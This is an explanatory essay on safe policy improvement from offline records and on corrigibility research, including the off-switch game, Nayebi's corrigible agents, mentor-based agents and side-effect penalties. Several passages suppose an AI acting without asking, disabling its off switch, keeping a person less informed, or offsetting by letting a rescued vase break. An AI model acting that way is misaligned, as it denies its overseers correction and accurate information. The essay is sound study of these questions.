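*V* is the largest possible total reward, *N* is the threshold, and *S* and *A* are the numbers of states and actions. The discount factor *γ* is how much a reward at the next step counts compared with one now. *G* is the gain over the baseline, as estimated from the records. If *G* is larger than the first term, *ζ* is negative and the method guarantees a real improvement.

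But the first term is usually very large. In one of their experiments, a simulated agent crosses a grid of 25 squares using four moves and earns 1 for reaching the far corner. The discount factor is 0.95, the baseline policy has a value of 0.4, and the best policy has a value of 0.6. To bring the first term down to 0.1 with 95% confidence, *N* must be about 33 million records for each move in each square. The experiments instead used thresholds such as 10 and 20. Engelen and colleagues say it is common to set the threshold by hand because the theory requires so many records. Their own method needs fewer, by orders of magnitude in some tests, because it pools records from situations known to share the same probabilities, such as one component failing in several configurations of a machine.

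In practice, the case for SPIBB rests on simulations. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 random sets of records for the grid and looked at the average result and the worst 1% of runs. Ordinary offline learning beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced disastrous policies, even from large sets of records. The baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the records, and the software built its policy around a lucky result. SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline even in the worst 1% of runs, with a slight exception when the threshold was low and there were very few records.

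An organisation benefits more from this caution when its current practice is already good. The researchers tested this by varying the quality of the baseline in other simulations, which had 50 states and randomly generated rules. When the baseline was barely better than acting at random, ordinary learning did better than SPIBB on small sets of records and was also safe, since almost any change was an improvement. When the baseline was close to the best possible policy, only the SPIBB methods avoided serious losses in the worst 1% of runs.

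Counting also becomes harder when no two states are alike, as with real patients. For a simulated helicopter, Laroche and colleagues replaced the count with a measure of how many recorded states were close to the current one. Ordinary learning produced policies that did worse than the baseline on average, while SPIBB improved on it. Closeness was easy to define for a helicopter's position and speed, but in a clinic someone would have to decide which patients are similar enough to count as evidence about each other.

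### Comparing both policies in the same possible world

In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) criticize a standard safety test that compares the worst plausible result of a new policy with the best plausible result of the baseline policy. These two results may depend on conflicting assumptions about the world. If the uncertainty is large enough, the baseline policy can fail the test when compared with itself.

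In their example, both policies end up in a poorly understood situation worth either +10 or −10. Before that, the new policy earns one extra point by making a better choice in a well-understood situation.

| | If the uncertain part goes well | If it goes badly |
|---|---|---|
| New policy | 11 | −9 |
| Baseline policy | 10 | −10 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 |

The standard test compares −9 with +10 and rejects the new policy, although it is better by one point in both worlds. Petrik and colleagues instead calculate a policy's improvement over the baseline in each possible world and look for the policy whose smallest improvement is largest. They call this *minimizing robust baseline regret*. As in SPIBB, uncertainty that affects both policies equally cancels out, and the resulting policy can follow the new policy in some states and the baseline in others. Earlier methods adopted or rejected a new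 policy as a whole. In the earlier dosing clinic example, an all-or-nothing choice would miss the five points gained by using the AI's dose only for familiar patients.

Sometimes only a random choice between changes guarantees an average gain over current practice. Suppose one change gains a point in the first possible world and nothing in the second, and another change does the reverse. Neither guarantees a gain on its own, but tossing a coin to choose between them gains half a point on average in either world.

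SPIBB gives up some of these gains for speed. Finding the best policy by Petrik's criterion is NP-hard, which in practice means no known method solves large cases efficiently. Petrik and colleagues therefore use a shortcut that assumes the records describe the baseline's own actions without error. This is often reasonable, because the baseline usually produced the records. In a simulation of customers using a website, the shortcut improved on the baseline even with few records, while trusting the estimates could do much worse than the baseline. Laroche and colleagues reply that when the baseline takes each action at least some of the time, as the doctors in the second clinic do, the shortcut assumes there is no uncertainty and amounts to ordinary learning.

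### When current practice never varies

SPIBB can learn from the second clinic because its doctors make different choices. A clinic that always follows one rule has no records of alternatives, so they would all fall below the threshold and the new policy would be the same as the old one. Many public rules also leave no records of alternatives.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, studied such a rule in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest there, a judge decides whether to require cash bail or release the person on a signature bond, which needs no cash up front. A scoring system helps the judge by raising a flag for violence if the person has at least four points for things like a violent charge or earlier convictions, and by making an overall recommendation on bail. In an experiment covering 1,891 cases, the judge saw the system's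 output in 948, chosen at random. But the system's rules never varied, so nobody with three points had a flag, and the data contain no direct evidence of what a flag would do in such a case.

The researchers filled this gap with assumptions, for example that a flag's effect can change only by a limited amount from one point total to the next. These assumptions give a range of possible effects for each untried action. The method then picks the rule with the best worst-case outcome and keeps the existing rule if no change is safe across the whole range.

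For the violence flag, the result depended on how much worse a new violent crime is judged to be than a flag, which the researchers counted as a harm because it may lead to detention. If the crime is judged less than 11 times as harmful, the safe change is to raise the threshold from four points to six, which would remove 95% of the flags. At 11 times or more, the threshold stays at four. Many people would put the harm of a violent crime well above that, so by their values the existing rule would stay in place. The researchers also used a confidence level of only 80%, which is lenient for a safety guarantee.

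The data were too noisy for the method to improve the overall bail recommendation. It kept the existing recommendation unless the researchers ignored statistical uncertainty or valued preventing a violent crime no more than avoiding a bail recommendation. One reason was that, for some of the scores where a stricter recommendation might have made sense, the records contained only two or three cases in which the system had recommended cash bail.

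Keeping the status quo here means only that these data can't show that another recommendation is better, not that the existing one is good. Defaulting to current practice in this way is sensible if there is separate evidence that the practice works. Otherwise it can keep a bad rule in place indefinitely, especially a rigid one, because if a rule never varies, the data contain no cases where an alternative was tried.

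### Improving the average while harming individuals

Ben-Michael and colleagues note that their method protects average outcomes, but that subgroups may still do worse. Individuals may also do worse. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) gives the example of a treatment that helps 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. The treatment raises the average, so a policy that maximizes the average would treat everyone. With enough records, SPIBB would also allow that policy.

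Jin and Egami put a limit on the harm rate instead. They consider outcomes that are either good or bad, and require that

P(the outcome under the policy is worse than without treatment) ≤ *α*

If *α* is 2.5%, the policy should harm no more than 25 of every 1,000 people on average. The fallback here is no treatment, but the same definition works if the fallback is an existing treatment.

Since nobody sees how the other option would have worked for the same person, nobody can count the people a policy harms. Among 100 unfamiliar patients in the dosing clinic, the rule's dose works for 80 and the AI's dose for 60, but both of these columns fit those figures:

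| Per 100 unfamiliar patients | Least possible harm | Most possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Both doses work | 60 | 40 |
| Only the current rule's dose works | 20 | 40 |
| Only the AI's dose works | 0 | 20 |
| Neither works | 20 | 0 |

Even a perfect experiment couldn't tell the two columns apart and could only set limits on the harm rate. A group's harm rate can't be higher than the share who do badly with the new treatment, or than the share who do well without it. The smaller of these shares is 40% for unfamiliar patients and 10% for familiar patients, the share for whom the AI's dose fails. The clinic's harm rate is therefore between 5% and 17.5% if it always accepts the AI's dose, and between zero and 7.5% if it accepts the AI's dose only for familiar patients.

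### Limiting the harm rate

*Conformal policy learning*, Jin and Egami's method, turns limits like these into a rule for each new person. In its simplest form, it uses an experiment that assigned people to treatment or no treatment with equal probability:

1. Use part of the data to predict how each kind of person will do with and without treatment, and set the rest aside.
2. In the data set aside, mark everyone whom the treatment *might* harm. This includes treated people who did badly, since they might have done well without treatment, and untreated people who did well, since treatment might have made them worse. Everyone else is in the clear. These marks are the proxy labels, and they may include too many people but never too few.
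3. For each kind of person, keep only the records from the group that should produce fewer marks. For familiar patients in the clinic, records of the AI's dose would mark about 10% as possibly harmed, and records of the old rule would mark 80%, so the method uses the former.
4. Rank people by their expected benefit divided by their greatest possible risk of harm.
5. For a new person, count the marked people who rank at least as high, and calculate

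*p* = (1 + number of marked people who rank at least as high) / (1 + number of records kept)

Under this method, a person gets the treatment if *p* is no more than *α* and the expected benefit is positive. With 999 records and an *α* of 2.5%, a new person with a positive expected benefit gets the treatment if at most 24 marked people rank as high or higher.

The number *p* is a *p-value*, a measure of how surprising something would be if a hypothesis were true. Here the hypothesis is that treatment would harm the new person. If that person comes from the same population as the records, they are as likely as anyone else to land at any position in the ranking. The chance that treatment would harm them and they still get a *p* of 2.5% or less is then at most 2.5%. Poor predictions in step 1 put the wrong people at the top of the ranking, so fewer people benefit, but the 2.5% limit still holds.

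The limit depends on new people resembling the people in the records, and unfamiliar patients may not. It also applies to the population as a whole, so the harm could be concentrated in one small group. Jin and Egami suggest reweighting the records when the mix of people changes and calibrating separately within any group that needs its own protection, but both methods require data on the people concerned.

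In simulated randomized experiments with a 10% limit, the method stayed within the limit while three alternatives far exceeded it. With ordinary records instead of an experiment, the method also has to estimate who tends to get treated. If both this estimate and the predicted outcomes were wrong, it could exceed the limit, but only moderately.

Jin and Egami also applied the method to a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in which people who believed a conspiracy theory talked to ChatGPT. For some, the chatbot argued against the theory, while the others had a neutral conversation. A good outcome meant rating one's belief below 50 out of 100 afterwards, and someone was "harmed" if the neutral conversation would have brought them below 50 but the persuasive one would not. These are the estimates for 667 people whose data the researchers had set aside for testing, with a limit of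 2.5%:

| Who gets the persuasive conversation | People | Belief below 50 | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 10.0% | 0% |
| Everybody | 667 | 27.4% | 3.9% |
| The method, maximizing good outcomes | 605 | 25.4% | 2.5% |
| The method, maximizing people treated | 615 | 25.0% | 2.1% |

The limit lowered the rate of good outcomes by about two percentage points. It is less clear whether it prevented much harm. The harm rates are estimates of the highest rate consistent with the data, and the 3.9% has a standard error of 1.1 points, so the true harm rate from treating everybody could have been under 2.5%.

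### Extending the idea to language models

A language model can give countless different answers to the same question, so counting records of each answer won't work. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares how likely an answer is under a new, untested policy and under an older policy known to be safe. Suppose the new policy is four times as likely as the old one to give a certain answer. Such answers are rarer in the old policy's data than they would be under the new policy, so each one counts four times in the estimate of how often the new policy would cause a problem.

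The user sets a limit on a type of failure, such as false medical claims. The method starts close to the old, safe policy and allows increasingly large departures toward the new one, stopping before the estimated failure rate plus a safety margin exceeds the limit. When the system runs, it draws answers from one of the two policies and rejects some of them, so that the answers it gives match the permitted blend. The same two policies can serve both cautious and bold users without retraining.

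This protects something different from what SPIBB protects, since the new policy might stay within the limit on false claims and still be less helpful than the old one. But when Prinster and colleagues used the method to design biological molecules, moderate risk limits sometimes improved the results, because the system wasted fewer trials on designs that couldn't work.

### Three treatments that rank in a circle

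*Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) shows that defining harm by comparing each person's outcome with what would have happened otherwise can lead to contradictory advice when there are more than two treatments and more than two outcomes. Its invented example concerns latent tuberculosis, an infection that hasn't yet become active disease. The possible outcomes, from worst to best, are death, extensively drug-resistant infection, multidrug-resistant infection, latent infection, a cure with side effects, and a cure without them.

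| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | Death (1/6) | Latent infection (5/6) |
| Strong antibiotics | Extensively drug-resistant infection (1/2) | Cure with side effects (1/2) |
| Weak antibiotics | Multidrug-resistant infection (5/6) | Cure without side effects (1/6) |

Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics help between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients and harm the rest. Compared with strong antibiotics, weak ones also help between 1/2 and 2/3 and harm the rest. A clinic that switches whenever a change helps at least as many people as it harms would go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. But weak antibiotics harm between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients compared with no treatment, so two changes that each met the clinic's rule would leave most patients worse off than at the start.

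This happens because the rule counts how many people are better or worse off but not by how much, so avoiding death counts the same as avoiding nausea. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to give each outcome a numerical value and compare averages, which can never produce a circle. But choosing the values is difficult. One of their scales ranks strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, while another reverses that ranking even though it puts the six outcomes in the same order.

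The circle doesn't refute Jin and Egami's method, which uses only two outcomes. Sawant and Stensrud say the problem doesn't arise in that case, at least when a harm and a benefit have equal weight. But reducing outcomes to two discards the same information about size. In the conspiracy study, a person whose belief fell from 51 to 49 counted as a success, while one whose belief fell from 100 to 55 did not.

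A milder version of the problem remains even with two outcomes. Suppose a clinic replaces its policy twice, each time keeping the harm rate below 2.5% compared with the policy then in use. Anyone worse off at the end than under the original policy must have been harmed by one of the two changes, so the total harm rate could approach 5%. The tolerated shortfall *ζ* can add up in the same way. A developer who updates a system every month should therefore compare each version with the original practice as well as with the previous month's version.

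A deeper disagreement is whether individual harm should matter separately from the average. Before treatment, nobody knows which patients are in the 40% who will lose, so each faces the same favourable bet. A clinic that cares only about expected results would offer it, while one that gives extra weight to "do no harm" might refuse. A patient who sees both options can decide whether to take the bet, which is a reason to show the fallback as well as building it into the software.

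### Telling the person when the fallback is in use

None of these methods requires the system to tell anyone when it is using the fallback. When policy learning with abstention hands a case back, the person at least knows there is no recommendation, but SPIBB always produces an action. In the second clinic, the screen might show "raise the dose" for one patient and "lower the dose" for the next. The two proposals look equally well founded, but the first comes from the software's analysis, while the second is a random draw that copies how often doctors used to lower the dose, because the software had too few records to do anything else.

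This matters because the doctors probably didn't lower doses at random. They may have done so for patients who complained of dizziness, which the records don't mention. SPIBB copies the 10% but not the reason, so it lowers the dose for the wrong patients. The guarantee doesn't cover this mistake, because it assumes that the recorded state contains everything relevant to the choice. Here, handing the decision to the doctor would preserve current practice better than imitating it. The software already knows which actions it has marked as uncertain, so it could display a message such as:

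> Raising the dose has worked slightly better than holding it for patients like this one. There are too few records to judge lowering it. Doctors here have lowered the dose for about 1 in 10 such patients, for their own reasons.

The guarantees also cover actions rather than advice. If a doctor follows some proposals and rejects others, the clinic is no longer following the policy the developer tested. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried to allow for this in Dane County by attaching the cost to the judge's bail decision instead of to the violence flag. They could then no longer find a safe change to the flag at any level of statistical confidence. The scoring system had little effect on judges' decisions, so they couldn't show from the data that a better flag would lead to better outcomes.

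## When does an AI system do better by letting a person stop it or take over?

Letting a doctor reject an AI's proposals weakens the developer's guarantees, but the doctor may have information the AI lacks. In the simplest model, an AI system whose only goal is good results for a person never does worse by giving that person the last word, provided the person judges correctly. If the person makes mistakes, including about what their fallback option is worth, giving them the last word can lead to worse results.

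### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagine an AI that has one action in mind and three ways to proceed. It can:

- act at once, without giving the person a chance to stop it
- switch itself off
- tell the person what it is about to do and wait, after which the person either allows the action or switches the AI off.

The action is worth *U* to the person, and switching the AI off is worth 0. The AI's goal is to get the person as much value as possible, but it is unsure what *U* is. The person knows *U*, although they couldn't have written down their preferences for the AI in advance. A rational person allows the action if *U* is positive and stops it if *U* is negative.

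Write E for the average over everything the AI considers possible. Acting gives E[*U*] and switching off gives 0, so without the person the AI can get the larger of these, max(E[*U*], 0). If it waits for a rational person, it gets *U* when *U* is positive and 0 otherwise, which averages E[max(*U*, 0)]. Since max(*U*, 0) is never below *U* and never below 0, its average can't be below either of theirs:

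E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

Waiting is therefore never worse, and it is strictly better if *U* could be either positive or negative. This holds even if the AI is 99% sure the action is good.

In the dosing clinic, giving the AI's dose automatically gains an average of 2.5 percentage points over the current rule, while waiting for a doctor who can tell familiar from unfamiliar patients gains 7.5.

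If *U* instead follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the action is harmful 31% of the time. Acting gives an average of 0.5 and waiting gives about 0.70, a gain of about 0.2. The gain rises to 0.57 if the standard deviation is 2 and almost disappears if it is 0.25, because an AI that is already almost sure of the answer has little to learn by asking. The figures in this example are new calculations from the game's rules, not results from the paper.

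### When the person makes mistakes

Waiting helps the AI only because the person's decision carries information about *U*. If lightning hit the off switch at random, the AI would sometimes get *U* and otherwise get 0, which can't beat the better of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't show the toddler a big red off switch, since the toddler's use of it would give the car almost no information about its driving.

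Most people fall somewhere between a toddler and a perfect judge. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow for any distribution of *U* and let the person's error rate differ between good and bad actions. Let *x* be the share of good actions that the person stops and *y* the share of bad actions that the person allows. If these errors don't depend on how good or bad the action is, the normal example gives

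waiting = 0.698 × (1 − *x*) − 0.198 × *y*

Here good actions add 0.698 to the average and bad ones subtract 0.198, so acting gives 0.5. Waiting is better if the person saves more by stopping bad actions than they lose by stopping good ones.

If a person is as likely to allow a bad action as to stop a good one, they can be wrong up to 22% of the time before the AI does worse by waiting for their decision than by acting. In the clinic, the limit is 40%, because the AI's bad doses do more harm relative to the benefit of its good ones. If the person allows some bad actions but never stops a good one, waiting can't do worse than acting, since acting lets every bad action through. If they stop every bad action, waiting still does worse once they also stop more than 28% of the good ones. So for an AI whose proposals are good on average, under-reliance, or stopping good actions, is the error that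 can make waiting worse than acting.

Real errors may be less costly than random ones, because people are more likely to notice when a lot is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a person who allows the action with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/*β*))

where a larger *β* means a less reliable person. If *β* is 1, the person stops an action worth 0.1 nearly half the time, but stops one worth 2 only 12% of the time. When *U* is normal with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the gain from waiting works out as

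*σ*² × (average responsiveness) − |*μ*| × (chance of being overruled)

Responsiveness is how much the probability of approval rises with *U*. The second term is what the AI would lose if the person overruled its best guess at random. A very unsure AI can therefore benefit from asking even an erratic person, as long as that person is more likely to approve better actions.

Exaggerating an AI system's uncertainty may make it more willing to wait for the person, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that it also makes the system less useful, because the system gets worse at choosing what to propose. This loss grows with the number of options. In their game, the person is also the only source of information about *U*. If the AI could find out another way, it might do better by disabling the switch, learning what it needs and then deciding. The game also leaves out the burden of being asked.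 In the normal example, asking isn't worthwhile if the interruption lowers the person's utility by more than 0.2.

These break-even points all depend on the AI's beliefs about *U*. A system that overrates its proposals will also be too quick to conclude that a person's mistakes justify bypassing that person. The calculations are therefore safer as a guide for developers, who can measure both error rates, than as a basis for an AI to decide when to ignore someone.

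### When the person misjudges the fallback

Setting the value of switching off to zero is harmless bookkeeping, because only the difference between the two options matters. But the game also assumes that the person knows what they will get if they stop the AI. Suppose they believe stopping is worth *b* when it is really worth 0. They then allow the action only if *U* is greater than *b*. In the normal example, the average result of waiting is

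0.5 × (1 − Φ(*b* − 0.5)) + φ(*b* − 0.5)

where φ is the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point.

| What the person thinks stopping is worth (true value: 0) | Result of waiting | Result of acting |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

If the person overrates stopping by more than about 1.02, or roughly one standard deviation, the AI does better by acting without them, because they stop too many good actions in the expectation that the fallback is better. If they underrate stopping, they let some harmful actions through and waiting gains less. But waiting is never worse than acting, whatever the distribution of *U*, because at worst they allow every action.

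The same thing happens in the clinic. Suppose the doctor knows that the AI's dose works for 60% of patients in one group and 90% in the other, but is unsure how well the current rule works. Its actual success rate is 80% in both groups. A doctor who believes the rule works for 95% rejects every proposal and succeeds with 80% of patients, which is worse than the 82.5% from accepting every dose automatically. A doctor who believes it works for 50% accepts every proposal and also succeeds with 82.5%. Any belief between 60% and 90% leads to the right choice for every patient.

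Underrating the fallback is more dangerous than overrating it when the AI's proposals are bad on average. If their value *U* averages −0.5, an AI acting alone should switch itself off, which gives a result of 0. If it instead asks someone who underrates stopping by 1.5, the average result is −0.18.

This is the formal argument for describing the fallback accurately. The person doesn't need to know its exact value, but an error large enough to change many decisions can cancel the benefit of asking them. A screen that makes the old rule look better than it is could leave patients worse off than one that offers no choice. Printing "should work in about 80 of 100" beside the current dose helps only if someone has checked that figure.

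### When each side knows something different

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that an AI can then do better by sometimes acting without asking, even if the person is perfectly rational.

In one of their examples, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the AI doesn't. The AI knows whether the code it has obtained is written for the old version or the new one, but the person doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

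| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing gets deleted) | +5 |

Suppose the AI always asks but can't tell the person which code it has. A person with version 1.0 faces an even chance of +3 or −5, so they refuse. A person with version 2.0 faces an even chance of −1 or +5, so they agree. The average result is 1.

The AI does better by running old code immediately and asking only about new code. Old code gains 3 half the time and loses 1 otherwise, so running it gains 1 on average. With new code, the person's answer prevents the crash. The average across the four cases is then (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

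If the AI could also tell the person which code it has, the person could choose correctly in all four cases, and the average would rise to 2. The paper shows more generally that if the AI can pass on everything it has observed, it can leave every decision to the person without loss. Describing the proposal accurately is therefore as important as describing the fallback accurately.

However, giving the person a little more information can make the AI ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI asks every time if the person sees only the first digit of the version number. If the person sees the full number, the best arrangement is for the AI to run one type of code without asking. The average result improves from 1 to 1.33, but the person loses the chance to stop the AI in half of the cases. Garber and colleagues also construct cases where letting the AI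 send one more message makes it ask less often.

The most worrying result is that giving a person more information can sometimes make things worse if they don't consider what the AI's decision to ask might reveal. The AI could then have a reason to keep that person less informed, even though both want the same outcome. A developer who relies on the AI to describe the fallback can't assume that an AI with good intentions will describe it fully.

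The model covers a single decision in which asking the person questions doesn't lower the payoff, and Garber and colleagues don't know how often such cases arise in practice. They also warn that the payoffs may leave out things people care about. Someone who values being asked for its own sake might reasonably prefer an average payoff of 1 with a veto to 1.75 without one.

### Ranking safety above the task

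In these models, the AI waits only if its calculations favour waiting. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes making it an objective in its own right. A *corrigible* AI is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi's version has five objectives, in this order:

1. Wait for the person's approval instead of acting or switching itself off.
2. Keep the off switch working.
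3. Say only true things.
4. Avoid side effects, measured by how much an action changes the expected scores on a set of other goals.
5. Do the task.

The AI maximizes a weighted sum of the five, with weights so far apart that no gain on the task can make up for acting without approval. Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, the AI's best policy is always to wait if it can, whatever the AI and the person each know.

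In the file example, this AI would ask about old code as well as new. If it asked without naming the code, the average result would fall from 1.75 to 1. Nayebi's version of the game lets the AI send a message, which could raise the average to 2. But the honesty objective penalizes only false statements, so an AI loses nothing on that objective by leaving out the fallback. Any incentive to mention the fallback has to come from the task, which ranks last.

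Nayebi also shows that a corrigible AI isn't necessarily beneficial, because it could wait for approval from someone who approves harmful actions. The proof that people are no worse off on average assumes that the person stops the AI whenever stopping has the better expected result, and that stopping does no harm on average. The second assumption isn't true everywhere, and a person who badly misjudges the fallback violates the first.

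The guarantee is much weaker for an agent that takes many steps. In the paper's first version, it requires each objective's safety margin to exceed 2*γ*/(1 − *γ*) times a sum that includes all four safety weights, where *γ* is the discount factor. The fourth objective's margin is at most its own weight, and the sum is more than four times that weight because the other three weights are larger. So 8*γ*/(1 − *γ*) must be less than 1, which means *γ* must be less than 1/9. Such an agent would value a reward two steps away at most about 1% as much as the same reward now, which rules out most planning. When the AI has learned its objectives imperfectly, the upper limit on the chance of failure also grows more than ninefold with each added step.

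The guarantee of benefit over many steps is even weaker, because it applies only if the expected task value in the worst safe situation is at least as high as the largest value possible in any single step. Ordinary tasks can't meet this condition. Nayebi also proves that if attackers can rewrite the agent, no general procedure can determine whether it will ever misbehave, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

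The single-decision result is still useful because it shows how to stop an AI from trading oversight for performance. But an agent built this way asks for approval at every step, so a job with a thousand actions would bring a thousand requests. With that many, a person could easily start approving without looking, and the assumption that the person is vigilant would fail.

### Asking a mentor to act

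In other research, the agent acts alone in familiar situations and hands control to a person, the *mentor*, in unfamiliar ones. The mentor chooses the action instead of approving the agent's choice. This resembles learning to defer, but the agent learns while it works, and a single mistake can be permanent.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) explains why such an agent needs help. If one action earns a reward of 1 every time and the other leads to a trap where the reward is 0 forever, an agent that doesn't know which is which can't find out safely. Any method that chooses correctly would choose the trap if the two actions were swapped.

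Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and what the mentor would do. It repeatedly picks one at random, in proportion to how likely it is, and follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. If not, the action could be a trap, so the agent asks the mentor to act. After each step, it updates its beliefs and drops hypotheses that have become unlikely.

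The proof assumes that the mentor never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best long-term action. The agent can therefore perform much better than the mentor. If the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, the limit on its average shortfall from the best possible policy falls to a tenth, while the number of requests grows only about tenfold. But the limits rise steeply with the number of hypotheses, and the agent's hypotheses must include the true one.

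*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent whose list of possible worlds can be infinite. The agent keeps enough of the most likely worlds to cover, say, 95% of its belief, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across those worlds. It asks the mentor to act if even the best plan could be worth nothing, or if a randomly drawn guess about the world and the mentor suggests that the mentor would do much better.

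In the long run, this agent does at least as well as its mentor, and the chance that it asks for help falls to zero. A sufficiently pessimistic version also probably never causes an event that hasn't happened before, unless the mentor causes it first. For example, if a chemical leak has never happened, one possible world matches the real one exactly until the first leak, after which every reward is zero. The agent's observations can't count against this world more than against the real one, so a pessimistic enough agent keeps considering it and treats any plan that causes a leak as worthless, even if nobody has told it what a leak is.

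A pessimistic agent also leaves unprecedented good events to the mentor. The agent requires too much computation except in very simple cases, and Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long it takes to match the mentor. Their performance guarantee also covers only what happens from the agent's current situation onward. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that an agent that has already fallen into a trap counts as a success by this kind of measure, because nothing it does afterwards makes any difference.

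### How many requests are enough?

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) measures the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is the product of the chances at each step. This standard is demanding because an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a catastrophe.

The first proof shows that, without further assumptions about the mentor's behaviour, any agent whose rate of requests for help falls towards zero can face situations in which it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor would certainly avoid one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections and makes the right action in each section independent of the others. An agent that asks too rarely never asks about most sections and has to guess in them.

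The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn from examples and if an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. The agent mostly follows what it has learned, but it asks the mentor occasionally at random and whenever the current situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the agent is about to take. Over time, the agent's added risk compared with the mentor and its rate of requests both approach zero.

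But they can do so very slowly. With *n* features describing each situation, the limit on requests over *T* decisions grows roughly as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2). Without constants and logarithmic factors, the limit for a million decisions is about 100,000 requests with one feature, 250,000 with two and 720,000 with ten. With ten features, halving the limit on added risk would take about two million times as many decisions. These are worst-case limits, and a real agent might need far less help, but they are no basis for promising that a clinic's software will soon stop asking.

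The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning rewards. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place, so falling into a trap counts fully against the agent. The agent's average shortfall and the rate at which it asks for help both approach zero, even if it never sees exactly the same situation twice. This agent is guaranteed only to come close to its mentor's results, while Kosoy's agent can surpass its mentor.

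### The mentor has to be safe

A guarantee of doing nearly as well as the mentor is worth little if the mentor causes accidents. Kosoy assumes a mentor who never enters a trap. Plaut and colleagues' 2024 proof doesn't require this, but they say that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid such uses without one.

Letting the mentor act has an advantage over asking for approval. Cohen and Hutter note that people may fail to recognize a dangerous sequence of actions when an AI carries it out, even if they would never take those actions themselves. For example, a nurse who has only used standard doses may treat patients safely without being able to tell whether an unusual combination of drugs is dangerous. If an AI proposes such a combination, the nurse can take over and treat the patient as usual without having to evaluate the AI's plan, which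 approval would require.

This advantage disappears if the AI hands over partway through its own plan. Suppose it has given two of three drugs in an unfamiliar combination and then asks the nurse to continue. Neither finishing nor stopping the combination is part of the nurse's normal practice, so a good record with standard doses no longer shows that the nurse is a safe mentor. The AI would have to ask before giving the first drug, or explain its plan well enough for the nurse to take it over. Handovers can lead to errors even when no plan is half-finished, like the missed treatments in Jabbour's experiment, so a developer who wants to rely on a mentor should measure how safely that person acts after a handover.

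## Is stopping or doing nothing a safe fallback?

When nobody can take over in time, the remaining fallback is for the AI system to stop. The off-switch game assigns stopping a value of 0, whatever the AI was doing. In practice, the value depends on when the system stops. A car that stops steering in a bend leaves the road, even though doing nothing is safe when it is parked. Researchers ran into this problem when they used inaction as a standard for judging AI behaviour, and two incidents with driverless cars show it on real streets.

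### Inaction as a yardstick

A *side effect* is a change that an agent's task didn't call for, such as a vase broken on the way across a room. Developers can't list every side effect in advance, so some researchers instead subtract a general penalty for changing the world from the agent's reward. The agent then needs something to measure change against. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare three options:

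- the *starting-state baseline*, which is the world as it was when the agent began
- the *inaction baseline*, which is the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything
- the *stepwise inaction baseline*, which is the world as it would be if the agent had acted as it did until now and then did nothing at this step.

In one of their tests, a vase moves along a conveyor belt and breaks at the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off the belt, and the test lasts 20 steps. An example with some invented details shows how the baselines differ. Suppose the vase breaks at step 5 if the agent does nothing. The agent lifts it off at step 3 and can then leave it off the belt or put it back. If the agent puts it back, the vase breaks at step 7. Under the first two baselines, the agent loses a point for every step at which the vase's condition (intact or broken) differs from the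 baseline. Under the third, it loses a point for each action that changes whether the vase ends up broken.

| Baseline | Leaves the vase off the belt | Puts the vase back |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 50 | 36 |
| Inaction | 34 | 48 |
| Stepwise inaction | 49 | 48 |

Under the inaction baseline, the agent does best by rescuing the vase, collecting the reward and then letting the vase break. Without the agent, the vase would be in pieces from step 5, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*. Their agents did it under most of the measures of change they tried with this baseline. The exceptions were mainly measures that penalize only irreversible losses. Lifting a vase off a belt is reversible, so these measures didn't penalize the rescue and the agent had nothing to offset.

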